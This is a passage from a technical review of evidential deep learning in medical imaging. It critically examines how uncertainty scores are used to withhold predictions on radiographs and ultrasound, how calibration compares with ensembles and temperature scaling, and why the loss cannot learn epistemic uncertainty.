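The abstract's main result is an improvement of 8%, to 0.91, but this compares a network that skipped the quarter of cases it was least certain about with one that skipped none. When both networks classify every image, the evidential network leads by 0.01, which could easily be chance on 565 images. The rest of the gain comes from withholding predictions.

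Almost any sensible way of skipping cases raises the AUROC. Suppose an ordinary softmax classifier gives four patients with a disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.55 and 0.4, and four without it 0.6, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1. It ranks 13 of the 16 possible pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.81. If it skips the four cases closest to 0.5, the AUROC rises to 1 because the same classifier now has an easier test. A fair comparison would let the earlier classifier skip 25% of cases too, using its own probabilities, but the paper did not do this for any of the five findings.

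The rising scores show that u is informative, since skipping cases at random would leave the AUROC about the same. Scarring is the best example. The evidential network is slightly worse than its predecessor on all cases, but its AUROC reaches 0.93 on the half with the lowest u.

Some of the other figures are harder to interpret. For granuloma, withholding predictions for half the cases brought the F1 score for negative cases above 0.99. About 283 images remained. If only five of them had a granuloma, a program that always predicted "no granuloma" would also score 0.99.

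Coverage is also measured separately for each finding. A network that answers 75% of cases for each of five findings may withhold predictions on different images for each. If those sets of images were unrelated, it would give all five answers on only 24% of radiographs. The true share is probably higher because findings often occur together, but a radiologist who opens an image to check for scarring will look at the rest of it as well. The network could save much less reading time than 75% suggests.

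Ghesu and colleagues found the same pattern in other kinds of images. For distinguishing left from right kidneys on ultrasound, the AUROC rose from 0.972 to 0.991 at 80% coverage, although an ordinary classifier did just as well at full coverage, with 0.974. For detecting small brain metastases on MRI, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.96, but only when the model withheld predictions for 80% of the cases, and the test included only 16 patients.

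### Rejecting by uncertainty or by probability

The journal paper makes one direct comparison between u and probability as a basis for withholding predictions, for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on ChestX-Ray8. The evidential network withheld predictions for the cases with the highest u. The earlier classifier withheld them for cases with a probability in a band around 0.5, and the band widened as coverage fell. Ghesu and colleagues concluded from the F1 scores that an ordinary classifier's probability alone is not an effective basis for rejection.

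That conclusion is too strong for the experiment. The two curves come from different networks, so they reflect the quality of both the classifier and the rejection rule. The band may also have been in the wrong place. For granuloma and fibrosis, the group set the earlier classifier's decision threshold where its F1 was highest, which for a rare finding can be far below 0.5. If the best threshold for effusion was 0.2, the doubtful cases were those near 0.2, and a band around 0.5 would have rejected images that were clearly positive by that threshold. Bernhardt and colleagues, who compared confidence scores more systematically, found the plain softmax probability hard to beat.

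A cleaner test would compare rejecting the evidential network's cases by its own probability with rejecting them by u. The two rules would often agree, because the formulas link the probability to u. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* proves that with K classes every class probability is at least u/K, which complements the upper limit given earlier. With two classes, the probability must lie between u/2 and 1 − u/2, so at u = 0.9 it must lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

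The example images in both papers fit this. One shows an effusion whose fluid looks unusual, with u = 0.90 and a probability of 0.45. These values imply that the network found about 0.2 units of evidence, all of it against an effusion. Another image, of poor quality, has u = 0.93 and a probability of 0.48. Either rule would have withheld the predictions for both images.

The rules differ on images with a lot of conflicting evidence, like the enlarged heart in the earlier example, which had a probability of 0.5 but a u of only 0.11. A cut-off on u would allow a prediction for that image, but could withhold one for an image with evidence of (2, 0), where u is 0.5 and the probability is 0.75. How often a lot of conflicting evidence arises depends on how the network was trained, and the two papers disagree on this point.

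### Two training recipes for the same results

Both papers print the penalty of Sensoy and colleagues in reverse, so that it falls on evidence for the correct class. The reported uncertainties suggest that the error is in the text, not the experiments. With the printed penalty at full strength, the loss on a perfectly clear image is lowest at u = 0.73, because the penalty grows with every unit of correct evidence. Yet the average u on ordinary test images was 0.16. The group must have used the original penalty or given the printed one very little weight.

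The papers also describe opposite schedules for λ, the weight on the penalty. In the 2019 paper, λ starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 and then 0.001 during training. In the journal paper, it starts at 0.1 and gradually increases. The two papers report the same AUROCs for the chest radiographs, so it is unclear which schedule produced them.

This matters more than a misprint usually would. Take a group of images that look identical, half with the finding and half without, and suppose the network gives equal evidence to both answers. The loss is then lowest at the following values:

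| λ | Evidence for each answer | u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | about 250 | 0.004 |

(The printed and original penalties give the same result here, since the evidence is equal on both sides.) A network that finished training at λ = 1 would withhold a prediction on these completely ambiguous images, while one that finished at 0.001 would make a prediction, giving each class a probability of 0.5. Real training stops well short of these ideal values, here after about 12 passes through the data. But a hospital would need to know the λ schedule to tell whether u can be used to identify ambiguous radiographs, and the published record gives two different schedules.

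### Uncertainty as a detector of wrong labels

When the four radiologists reread the ChestX-Ray8 test images for pleural effusion, they changed some of the labels that software had taken from the reports. The average uncertainty u was 0.41 on the images with changed labels and 0.16 on the rest. The network's AUROC was 0.976 on the images with unchanged labels, compared with 0.89 on all 689 images.

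Ghesu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network can recognise where annotation errors occurred. More probably, u marks difficult images, which are mislabelled more often. According to the radiologists, some of the changed labels were on easy images, where the software had presumably misread the report. A large, obvious effusion labelled "none" might get 17 units of evidence for effusion, a probability of 0.95 and u = 0.11. The error shows in the mismatch between the probability and the label, which any accurate classifier could reveal, and not in u. Uncertainty on the images with changed labels ranged from 0.1 to 1, so some were no more uncertain than the average correctly labelled image.

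The group then used u to clean the training data. They removed the most uncertain 5%, 10% or 15% of training images, retrained the network on the rest and tested it on the same 689 images.

| Training images removed | AUROC | F1, effusion present | F1, effusion absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 15% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

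The improvement is credible because the test labels came from the radiologists. If the test had used the original labels, a higher score could have meant only that the network reproduced the software's mistakes more closely.

Still, this is one finding and one test set, with no sign of repeated training runs. A comparison with images removed by another criterion, such as strong disagreement between label and prediction, would show whether u works better as a filter. Filtering by u also has a drawback that the AUROC may not reflect. The two high-uncertainty images described above, one with oddly placed fluid and one of poor quality, both showed real effusions. A filter would drop training images like these, so the retrained network would have fewer chances to learn them.

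### COVID-19 and kinds of image absent from training

Khosravi, Faghani and Ashraf-Ganjouei (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in COVID-19 Detection Using Evidential Deep Learning*, tested u on kinds of image the network had never seen. Their dataset has 6,054 chest radiograph studies in four groups: normal, typical of COVID-19 pneumonia, indeterminate and atypical. Indeterminate images have shadows whose location neither suggests COVID-19 nor rules it out, such as on one side only. Atypical images show signs of other problems, such as a collapsed lung or a single nodule. They trained a small network, EfficientNet B0, on only the normal and typical images.

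The evidential network classified 88.77% of the test images correctly, against 87.22% for the same network trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Those percentages match 403 and 396 correct answers out of 454, a difference of seven images, which is about what chance alone would produce. Evidential training therefore does not seem to have reduced accuracy.

The median uncertainties are more interesting. The third column converts each into the amount of evidence it stands for.

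| Group | Median u | Units of evidence | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical COVID-19 | 0.07 | 27 | Yes |
| Normal | 0.25 | 6 | Yes |
| Indeterminate | 0.32 | 4.3 | No |
| Atypical | 0.35 | 3.7 | No |

Uncertainty is correctly highest for the two unseen groups. But the large gap is between the two familiar groups, typical COVID-19 and normal, and normal images differ from unfamiliar ones by only about two units of evidence. This may be because a typical COVID-19 image has definite features, while a normal image is defined by their absence.

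A hospital would struggle to choose a cut-off that separates these groups. At 0.25, the network would withhold a prediction for half of the normal images. If the medians held for the whole dataset, that would send about 840 of the 1,676 normal chests to a radiologist. At 0.35, the network would classify half of the atypical images and more than half of the indeterminate ones, or about 240 and at least 520 cases on the same assumption. Raising the cut-off from 0.25 towards 0.35 would withhold fewer normal images but classify more atypical and indeterminate ones. Every atypical or indeterminate case it classified would be wrongly labelled "normal" or "typical COVID-19". The label could also look fairly confident, since u = 0.35 still allows a probability of up to 0.82.

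Khosravi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cut-off for deciding which studies need a second opinion. Their example images suggest that u detects gross differences much better than subtle ones. A side view of a normal chest had u = 0.99, while a normal frontal view had 0.04. But an indeterminate image had only 0.17, below the median for normal chests. Software could identify a side view without measuring uncertainty, so the indeterminate cases are the more useful test.

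### Learning from reports marked uncertain

Radiologists often hedge, and the large dataset CheXpert records this by labelling findings as positive, negative or uncertain. Developers have usually treated the uncertain labels as positive or negative, or ignored them. *AdURA-Net* (Aich Roy and Bhattacharya, 2026) uses them to teach the network when to withhold a prediction.

AdURA-Net has two sets of outputs on top of one DenseNet. The first gives an ordinary probability for each finding and is trained only on definite labels. The second gives the evidence for and against each finding, and is trained with the digamma loss when the label is definite. When the label is uncertain, the loss includes a term proportional to S, the total evidence plus two, and the network can reduce that term only by producing less evidence. If the uncertainty u = 2/S exceeds 0.4, which means fewer than three units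 of evidence, AdURA-Net replaces the probability with "uncertain".

The design differs from the standard method in two ways that affect the meaning of u. First, the loss has no penalty on misleading evidence, so it doesn't discourage large amounts of evidence on both sides when definite labels conflict. A high u therefore mostly means that an image resembles those with uncertain labels. Second, the probability comes from a separate output, so u no longer limits it. The network could give a probability of 0.99 with u = 0.39 and report the finding as present.

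For five findings, Aich Roy and Bhattacharya report an AUROC of 0.933 and an accuracy of 95.3% on the cases where the network made a prediction. The network correctly withheld a prediction on 46.8% of the cases labelled uncertain. The AUROC pools all five findings, which can raise it because some findings are mostly positive and others mostly negative. The average AUROC over separate findings is 0.881, about the same as for an ordinary DenseNet with uncertain labels counted as positive (0.883) or negative (0.874), although the three tests used the labels differently.

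A bigger problem is that the "uncertain" labels probably include blank ones. For an enlarged heart, the paper lists 7,546 negative, 22,463 positive and 153,367 uncertain training images, which would mean that radiologists expressed uncertainty about the heart in 84% of reports. CheXpert leaves a label blank when the report does not mention a finding, but the three counts add up to almost exactly the whole training set, which leaves no room for blanks. When a report does not mention the heart, the heart usually looked normal, so AdURA-Net may have learned to find little evidence on many normal hearts.

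The validation images have about 27,900 uncertain labels and 10,300 definite ones across the five findings. If the network withheld a prediction on 46.8% of the uncertain ones, it answered roughly 14,800 of them. At least 59% of its answers were then on uncertain labels, even if it answered every definite case. Those answers can't be checked, so the 95.3% accuracy can only describe its answers on definite labels. The paper doesn't report what share of the definite cases the network answered, so the accuracy can't be plotted on a risk-coverage curve.

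Aich Roy and Bhattacharya acknowledge that the uncertain labels mix real doubt with failures of the software that read the reports, and they recommend testing on other datasets. They tested the network on pneumonia and COVID-19 images from outside CheXpert, using an energy score calculated from the logits. The scores were closer to zero than an ordinary DenseNet's, which they interpret as lower confidence. But two networks trained with different losses may have logits of different sizes on every image, so the test would need to show that the same network scores unfamiliar images differently from familiar ones.

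### Children's pneumonia and knee arthritis

*A Dirichlet Distribution-Based Trust-Adaptive Ensemble Approach for Pneumonia Classification* (Harib, Fouad and Mahmoud, 2026) draws its evidence from eight existing networks that detect pneumonia in children's radiographs. It converts each network's output into support for "pneumonia", "normal" or "indeterminate", weights that support by a trust score and combines the results in a Dirichlet distribution. The system withholds a prediction when the total evidence is low or the leading classes are too close. The second condition catches cases where the evidence is ample but almost evenly split, which a cut-off on u alone would miss.

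On 200 test images, a simple majority vote was right 94.5% of the time. This fell to 83.0% when the group reversed the answers of two networks. The weighted system made no errors in either setting and withheld a prediction in only 1% to 2% of cases.

The majority vote made 11 mistakes. The new system made none and withheld predictions on at most four images, so at least seven of the corrections must have come from the trust weights. If the system sets those weights using the correct labels of the test images, the result is optimistic. Even if it doesn't, making no errors in about 197 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.5%.

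Two papers from Northeastern University in Shenyang apply evidential learning to knee radiographs. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Since the grades are in order, both papers predict a position on the scale instead of evidence for five separate classes. The network outputs four numbers. γ is the predicted severity, and ν, α and β describe its uncertainty:

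variance between similar knees = β / (α − 1)

variance of the prediction itself = β / (ν(α − 1))

The first variance is the aleatoric uncertainty and the second is the epistemic uncertainty. ν acts like a number of past observations, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ν grows. For example, γ = 1.6, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 0.5 give variances of 0.25 and 0.0625, or standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25. The prediction of 1.6 rounds to grade 2, but it is only 0.1 above the boundary with grade 1, so either grade is plausible.

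*AGE-Net* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes referring knees that are both close to a boundary and uncertain. Its network agreed with the recorded grades at a weighted kappa of 0.902 on 1,240 test radiographs and 0.864 on 3,922 knees from a separate American survey. This kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The drop is small for an outside dataset, but the group had first removed 869 outside knees by hand because the images were degraded or badly aligned, and a useful uncertainty measure should rise on such images.

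AGE-Net's errors grew with its uncertainty, and its average error fell as it withheld predictions for more cases. According to the results section, calibration needs a fuller check before anyone relies on this, but the discussion calls the same uncertainty "exceptionally calibrated". The paper does not compare the evidential output with a simpler one that also estimates uncertainty, and lists that comparison among its planned experiments.

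*ClinNet* (Li and Zhou, 2026) reports similar results from a network that compares the inner and outer sides of the knee. Its weighted kappa was 0.892. Misclassified knees had higher epistemic uncertainty than correctly classified ones, and accuracy rose steadily as the network withheld predictions on more cases. The network was not tested on outside data, and the paper has a placeholder where the dataset's name should be. Like AGE-Net, the paper compares its network with eight or more others on grading accuracy but not on rejection curves, so any advantage of evidential uncertainty over an ordinary confidence score remains untested on knees.

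Other recent work on radiograph classifiers has the same aims but doesn't use evidential training. *Reliable Dental Radiograph Diagnosis via Calibrated Hybrid Representation Learning* reports 99.1% accuracy and low calibration error on images of single teeth. *Knowing When Not to Decide* withholds predictions on chest radiographs based on the entropy of the probabilities or on a confidence interval. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) uses Monte Carlo dropout on a chest classifier trained on 137,593 images, and reports that variation between passes flags confident predictions that are prone to error.

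In a standard two-class evidential network, a prediction with a probability of 0.95 or more always has an uncertainty u of 0.10 or lower. Any cut-off above 0.10 therefore lets all of these predictions through, including the wrong ones.

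## Independent comparisons: is evidential uncertainty well calibrated?

Most of the evidential classifiers described so far were tested by their own developers, who rarely reported calibration. MERIT's developers did, and their classifier was less well calibrated than variational inference. *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baur, Samek and Ma, 2025) compared 13 uncertainty methods on the same radiographs. Almost all had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04, but the evidential classifier's was about 0.4.

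### Thirteen methods on the same chest radiographs

The radiographs come from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection with labels for 14 findings, each marked negative, positive or uncertain. Baur and colleagues used two small networks, ResNet18 and a transformer called ViT-Tiny. They trained each method five times from different random starts and averaged the results. The evidential version gives each finding its own Beta distribution, as Ghesu and colleagues' chest classifier does.

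The competing methods include a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling. They also include a shallow ensemble, which attaches several output layers to one network, and SWAG, which samples weights from around the point where training ended. Others train the network to predict its own loss or whether its answer is correct. Two of the methods work only on transformers, and one of these is an earlier design by Baur.

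| Test | What it measures | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | Whether uncertainty is higher on radiographs altered with noise, blur or masks | AUROC from 0.55 to 0.99 |
| Uncertain labels | Whether uncertainty is higher on findings labelled "uncertain" | AUROC from 0.58 to 0.62 |
| Mistakes | Whether uncertainty is higher on wrong answers | AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Abstention | Average accuracy as the least certain cases drop out | 0.82 to 0.84 |
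| ECE | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Below 0.04 |
| Maximum calibration error | Largest gap in any confidence group | About 0.2 for ViT-Tiny, above 0.25 for ResNet18 |

With ResNet18, only the evidential network, the two ensembles and SWAG detected corrupted images with an AUROC above 0.9. With ViT-Tiny, only the ensembles did. Baur and colleagues do not list the evidential network among the methods that did unusually badly on the next three tests. It failed only the two calibration tests, with both ResNet18 and ViT-Tiny. The ensembles were the most reliable overall, and Baur and colleagues recommend them whenever a developer has the resources to run them.

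The detection scores are somewhat inflated. The alterations were severe enough to lower the networks' diagnostic AUROC by about 20%, so many of the altered images probably looked plainly wrong. For each of the first four tests, the group also calculated total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and reported whichever scored highest, whereas a hospital would have to choose one in advance.

No method did well on the uncertain labels, where an AUROC of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance. Those labels reflect hedged wording in the radiologists' reports, which often disagree with the images, so the test may be a poor measure of how ambiguous the images are.

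The benchmark also examined whether epistemic uncertainty detects corrupted images better than aleatoric uncertainty does, as it should. For the evidential network, it did with ResNet18 but not with ViT-Tiny. This result is hard to compare with those of the other methods because the paper's formulas define the terms differently across methods. The entropy of the average probability is the total uncertainty for ensembles but the aleatoric uncertainty for the evidential network.

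### Why poor probabilities can come with good detection

A classifier that assigns its answers a probability of 0.55 and is right 95% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40. If it assigns 0.55 on every clean radiograph and 0.51 on every corrupted one, these probabilities still separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

As in Bernhardt and colleagues' simulation, a hospital with a suitable cut-off would still refer the right patients, but the probabilities would be misleading. A radiologist who read "no effusion, 55%" would recheck an answer that is nearly always correct, and could not sensibly combine that 55% with other evidence about the patient.

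Baur and colleagues do not report whether the evidential network was over-confident or under-confident, but it was probably under-confident. Over-confidence alone can produce an ECE of 0.4 only if the network is wrong at least 40% of the time, because confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate. An error rate that high would have stood out in the abstention test.

### A penalty that also falls on correct evidence

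Sensoy and colleagues penalise only misleading evidence, but the formula in Baur and colleagues' appendix penalises the whole Beta distribution, including the evidence for the true label.

This could make a network far too cautious. For a finding that is plainly present, the printed loss at full strength (λ = 1) is lowest when the network produces only a third of a unit of evidence, which gives a probability of 0.57 and u = 0.86. At λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.82. The original penalty does not limit the probability in this way.

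A network with a confidence of 0.57 and an accuracy of 97% would have an ECE of 0.40, the reported figure. At 85% accuracy, the ECE would be 0.28. The penalty could therefore explain much of the result, and perhaps all of it for findings that are rare and easy to rule out.

This is an inference from the printed formula. Baur and colleagues do not give their value of λ, their code may differ from the appendix, and they did not train a version with the original penalty. They took each method's settings from an earlier benchmark on everyday photographs, and those settings may not suit radiographs.

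Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, also print the penalty on all evidence and describe it as a common approach, so the formula is not an isolated slip. They report that evidential results depend heavily on the loss, the penalty and the function that turns logits into evidence. The benchmark's 0.4 may therefore reflect only one version of evidential training. But a developer who copied a published formula could easily end up with that version, which is a practical weakness of the method.

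### Temperature scaling and the ultrasound audit

Baur and colleagues tested temperature scaling as a competing method but did not apply it to the evidential network. In August 2026, Song, Sun and colleagues applied the same correction to models trained with and without the evidential method. Their paper, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, examined whether an elaborate evidential classifier for ultrasound was worth its complexity.

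The experiments used two public image collections, each with ten classes. One has 4,403 images of the breast, kidney, pelvis, ovary and thyroid. The other has 16,520 images of the breast, kidney and liver, including five stages of liver fibrosis. Each collection was split into 65% for training, 10% for choosing the best version of the network, 5% for fitting the temperature and 20% for the final test. Every candidate started from the same small pretrained network and was trained ten times with matched random seeds.

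The clearest comparison is between two copies of a simple network that differ only in their loss, one using ordinary cross-entropy and the other the digamma version of the evidential loss.

| ECE | Five organs, before scaling | Five organs, after scaling | Three organs, before scaling | Three organs, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| Evidential training | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.013 |

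On the five-organ collection, evidential training looked better before scaling, but ordinary training was ahead afterwards. On the three-organ collection, ordinary training was better both before and after. The elaborate network followed the same pattern on the five organs, where its evidential version scored 0.051 against 0.085 for ordinary training before scaling and 0.039 against 0.029 afterwards (lower is better). The gaps after scaling are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they do not establish that evidential training is worse. However, fitting a single number, as scaling does, was enough to replace its initial advantage.

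Ordinary training also ranked its errors better. Its area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.051 against 0.088 for evidential training on the five organs, and 0.003 against 0.010 on the three. The two simple networks classified about equally well.

Evidential training did have an advantage on some unfamiliar images. The evidential version of the simple five-organ network distinguished fetal scans from its usual images with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.936 for the ordinary version. The three-organ networks scored 0.930 and 0.933 on lung scans, so evidential training had no advantage there. Song and colleagues recommend ordinary training with temperature scaling for images like those in the training set, but under their rule for unfamiliar images, they could not call it a safe replacement in general.

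The audit also tested the elaborate evidential network trained on the five organs, unchanged, on 648 breast images from the other collection. The network separated benign from malignant images with 59.5% accuracy. Its ECE was 0.183, and applying the temperature fitted on the original images made it slightly worse, at 0.194. The audit did not test the ordinary network this way, so it does not show which kind of training transfers better.

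The public sources included no patient identifiers, so images of one patient may appear in both the training and test sets and inflate all the scores.

A more important limitation is how confidence was calculated. Song and colleagues applied softmax to the logits of both networks, which makes the comparison even but leaves out the evidential network's own probabilities, α_k/S. Their loss also penalises all evidence, and with ten classes and λ = 1, the loss on a perfectly clear image is lowest at about one unit of correct evidence. The evidential probability of the correct class would then be 2/11, or 0.18, which would give an ECE of about 0.6 for a classifier that is right about 80% of the time. This is again an inference, because the group kept each network's best version, which may have been saved before the penalty reached full strength. The audit therefore tests how evidential training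 affects the logits, but provides little evidence on whether evidential probabilities or u are calibrated.

### Three confidences from one scan

Evidential classifiers have no single agreed measure of confidence. Researchers use the top class probability, 1 − u, or the softmax probability of the underlying logits. The three scans from the fibrosis example show how much these measures can differ. The last column assumes that the network converted its logits to evidence with softplus.

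| | Evidence for S1, S2, S3, S4 | Top probability | 1 − u | Softmax of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0, 1, 3, 12 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.9999 |
| Scan B | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Scan C | 0, 0, 8, 8 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The network's confidence in S4 for scan A is 0.65, 0.80 or nearly 1, depending on the measure. If the network is right on 65% of scans like this one, the top probability (0.65) is perfectly calibrated and 1 − u (0.80) is off by 0.15. If it is right on 80%, 1 − u is perfectly calibrated and the top probability is off by 0.15. The same network could have a good or a bad ECE on the same images, depending on which confidence measure is used.

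The ranking of the three scans also changes. A hospital that referred the scan with the lowest confidence to a radiologist would send scan B if it used the top probability or 1 − u, but scan C if it used softmax. Changing the confidence measure can therefore change which patients are referred, unlike changing the temperature in a two-class network.

1 − u is flawed as a probability of being right because nothing in its formula links it to accuracy. With no evidence it is zero, although a blind guess among four equally common stages would be right a quarter of the time. For scan C it is 0.80, even though the evidence is evenly split.

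### Eight fusion methods measured with 1 − u

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-view Random-set Learning*, measured the calibration of eight evidential methods for combining views, using 1 − u as confidence. The supplement to the November 2026 paper repeats the calculation on the same trained networks and test data, using the top class probability as confidence instead. None of the eight datasets is medical; they include handwritten digits, indoor and outdoor scenes, birds, plant leaves, and emotions in recorded conversations.

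Averaged over the eight datasets, the ECE of the evidential methods ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 with 1 − u as the confidence measure and from 0.37 to 0.54 with the top probability. Three methods without evidential training averaged 0.11, 0.14 and 0.19. The choice of measure affects individual results, but the evidential methods as a group were worse calibrated with either one.

The choice of confidence measure greatly affects some of those results. On a dataset of bacteria and similar organisms, *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, which merges opinions with Dempster's rule, had an ECE of 0.09 when confidence was 1 − u and 0.38 when it was the top probability. Its accuracy was 56.76% in all five training runs, which suggests that it predicted the same class for every input. If so, the 0.09 is another low ECE from a useless classifier.

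Some of the worst figures are due to a large number of classes. On the leaf dataset, which has 100 species, one evidential method was right 96.6% of the time, yet its top probability averaged only about 0.02. A network needs 1,880 units of evidence to give one class a probability of 0.95 when there are 100 classes, compared with 18 units when there are two. Most diagnostic tasks have between two and five classes, so the averages above probably overstate the problem for medicine.

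The conversation dataset, which has three classes and the most examples, supports this. With the top probability as the confidence measure, the eight evidential methods had ECEs between 0.06 and 0.21, while the three ordinary methods all had about 0.35. The evidential methods were better calibrated on the dataset whose number of classes is most like that of a diagnostic task, but one dataset is weak evidence.

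The rule for combining views also affects calibration. Xu and colleagues' method averages the views' evidence instead of using Dempster's rule, and its average ECE with 1 − u was 0.54, against 0.30 for *Trusted Multi-View Classification*. On handwritten digits both were about 97% accurate, but their ECEs were 0.60 and 0.16. Averaging leaves less total evidence, which worsens calibration when a network is already underconfident.

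Zuo and colleagues were promoting their own method, which had the lowest average ECE, 0.046. It also uses belief masses and Dempster's rule, but it allows mass on pairs of classes and trains the final probabilities with ordinary cross-entropy. Its result suggests that the other methods are poorly calibrated because of how they learn the amount of evidence, not because of Dempster–Shafer theory itself.

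Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained a network on a task with few images and many classes, without phasing in the penalty slowly enough. The network produced ever more evidence, spread evenly over the classes, and its accuracy fell to chance. Its ECE based on the top probability was still very low, because confidence and accuracy were both at chance level. An ECE based on 1 − u would be very high, because u is close to zero in such a network. They recommend looking at how confidence and accuracy vary together instead of relying on ECE alone.

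### Other head-to-head tests on medical images

An older study found a benefit from evidential training. Dawood, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Deep Learning Model Calibration Using Evidential Neural Networks And Uncertainty-Aware Training*, trained networks to spot artifacts in MRI scans of blood flow through the heart. The scans came from 910 patients, and a tenth of the data was used for testing. They measured calibration with adaptive ECE, which fits the confidence groups to the data, and averaged the results of ten training runs.

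With ResNet18, evidential training cut the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.06 and left accuracy about the same, at 66.0% against 64.8%. With LeNet5, a much smaller network, the calibration error was 0.12 with either kind of training. Adding a loss term that rewards a network for being uncertain when it is wrong reduced the evidential LeNet5's error to 0.06.

On handwritten digits, evidential training made calibration worse. LeNet5's calibration error rose from 0.003 to 0.05 on clean images, and ResNet18's from 0.003 to 0.01. Underconfidence would explain part of this pattern, since it harms calibration much more when the network is right 99% of the time than when it is right two-thirds of the time. It does not explain the results on the noisiest digits, where ResNet18 was right about 61% of the time with either kind of training but had a calibration error of 0.13 with evidential training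 and 0.01 without.

The 2023 study chose its settings by accuracy on held-out images and did not include temperature scaling or an ensemble. Given the ultrasound results, temperature scaling might have removed much of the ResNet18 gain.

Ensembles have done well elsewhere too. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of classifiers that recognise standard views of the fetus. Only 19 reported any calibration measure, and seven used evidential classifiers. Deep ensembles had the lowest ECE in five head-to-head comparisons. Among studies that reported ECE, the median was 0.08 on ordinary test images and 0.17 on images that differed in, for example, the machine's manufacturer or the stage of pregnancy.

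For chest radiographs, *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Laksara and Thayasivam, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.07 for an ensemble of nine networks and 0.76 for Monte Carlo dropout. The study did not test an evidential classifier. Monte Carlo dropout had an ECE below 0.04 in Baur and colleagues' benchmark, and the difference shows how much an ECE can depend on its definition.

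The 0.76 cannot be an ordinary ECE. Laksara and Thayasivam also report a negative log-likelihood of 0.25 for the dropout model. This is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For a yes-or-no finding, −ln(q) is never smaller than 1 − q, and the average of 1 − q is never smaller than the ECE, so the ECE could not have been higher than 0.25. The 0.76 may come from comparing the probability that a finding is present with the share of correct answers. A model that gives a rare finding a probability of 0.1 and correctly answers "absent" 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but this comparison would show a gap of 0.8.

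### The calibration results side by side

The rows below use different measures of confidence, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | Task | Confidence measure | Evidential ECE | Rival ECE | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baur and colleagues | 14 findings on chest radiographs | Class probability | About 0.4 | Below 0.04 for almost all of 12 methods | Outside group comparing existing methods |
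| Song and colleagues | Ultrasound, five organs | Softmax of logits | 0.057, or 0.044 after scaling | 0.078, or 0.031 after scaling | Outside group auditing an elaborate evidential design |
| Song and colleagues | Ultrasound, three organs | Softmax of logits | 0.048, or 0.013 after scaling | 0.017, or 0.009 after scaling | Same group |
| Zuo and colleagues | Eight non-medical datasets | 1 − u for evidential methods, top probability for rivals | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.05 to 0.19 | Developers of a rival method |
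| Zuo and colleagues | Same datasets | Top probability | 0.37 to 0.54 | 0.05 to 0.19 | Developers of a rival method |
| Dawood and colleagues | Artifacts in heart MRI, ResNet18 | Unspecified, with adaptive ECE | 0.06 | 0.17 | Outside group |
| Dawood and colleagues | Artifacts in heart MRI, LeNet5 | Unspecified, with adaptive ECE | 0.12 | 0.12 | Outside group |

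## Mathematical analysis: what evidential uncertainty measures

A better penalty or a fitted temperature might fix poor calibration. A more basic objection is that a network cannot learn from training how uncertain it should be about its predicted probabilities, because the training data do not contain that information. Each radiograph has one label, which can show that the patient had an effusion but not how sure anyone should be that the probability of one was 0.7.

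The network can learn the 0.7 because similar images can be pooled. If 70 of 100 similar radiographs carry the label "effusion", the loss is lowest when the network gives 0.7. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that the labels provide no similar target for how confident the network should be in that probability. An image has a single true probability, which appears as a frequency in the labels of similar images. The right degree of confidence depends on what the network has seen, and no label frequency corresponds to it.

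### Why the number of images drops out

Suppose a two-class network cannot tell a group of images apart, and a share p of them show the finding. If the network has learned to give these images the probability p, its total S, which is the evidence plus two, can still vary, and the loss determines its value.

The part of the squared-error loss that compares p with the labels does not involve S. The variance part, added up over both classes, is

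2p(1 − p)/(S + 1)

With p = 0.7, the variance term 2p(1 − p)/(S + 1) is 0.084 at S = 4, 0.020 at S = 20 and 0.002 at S = 200. Because more evidence always lowers this term, no finite value of S is best without a penalty, and u = 2/S heads towards zero whether the group has ten images or ten thousand.

The penalty pushes the other way. In the original 2018 loss it covers only evidence for the wrong class, whose alpha is (1 − p)S for images with the finding and pS for images without it. The KL divergence for a single alpha is ln α − 1 + 1/α, which grows like ln α once α is large. Averaged over the group, the penalty therefore grows like λ ln S, and the loss changes with S roughly as

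2p(1 − p)/S + λ ln S

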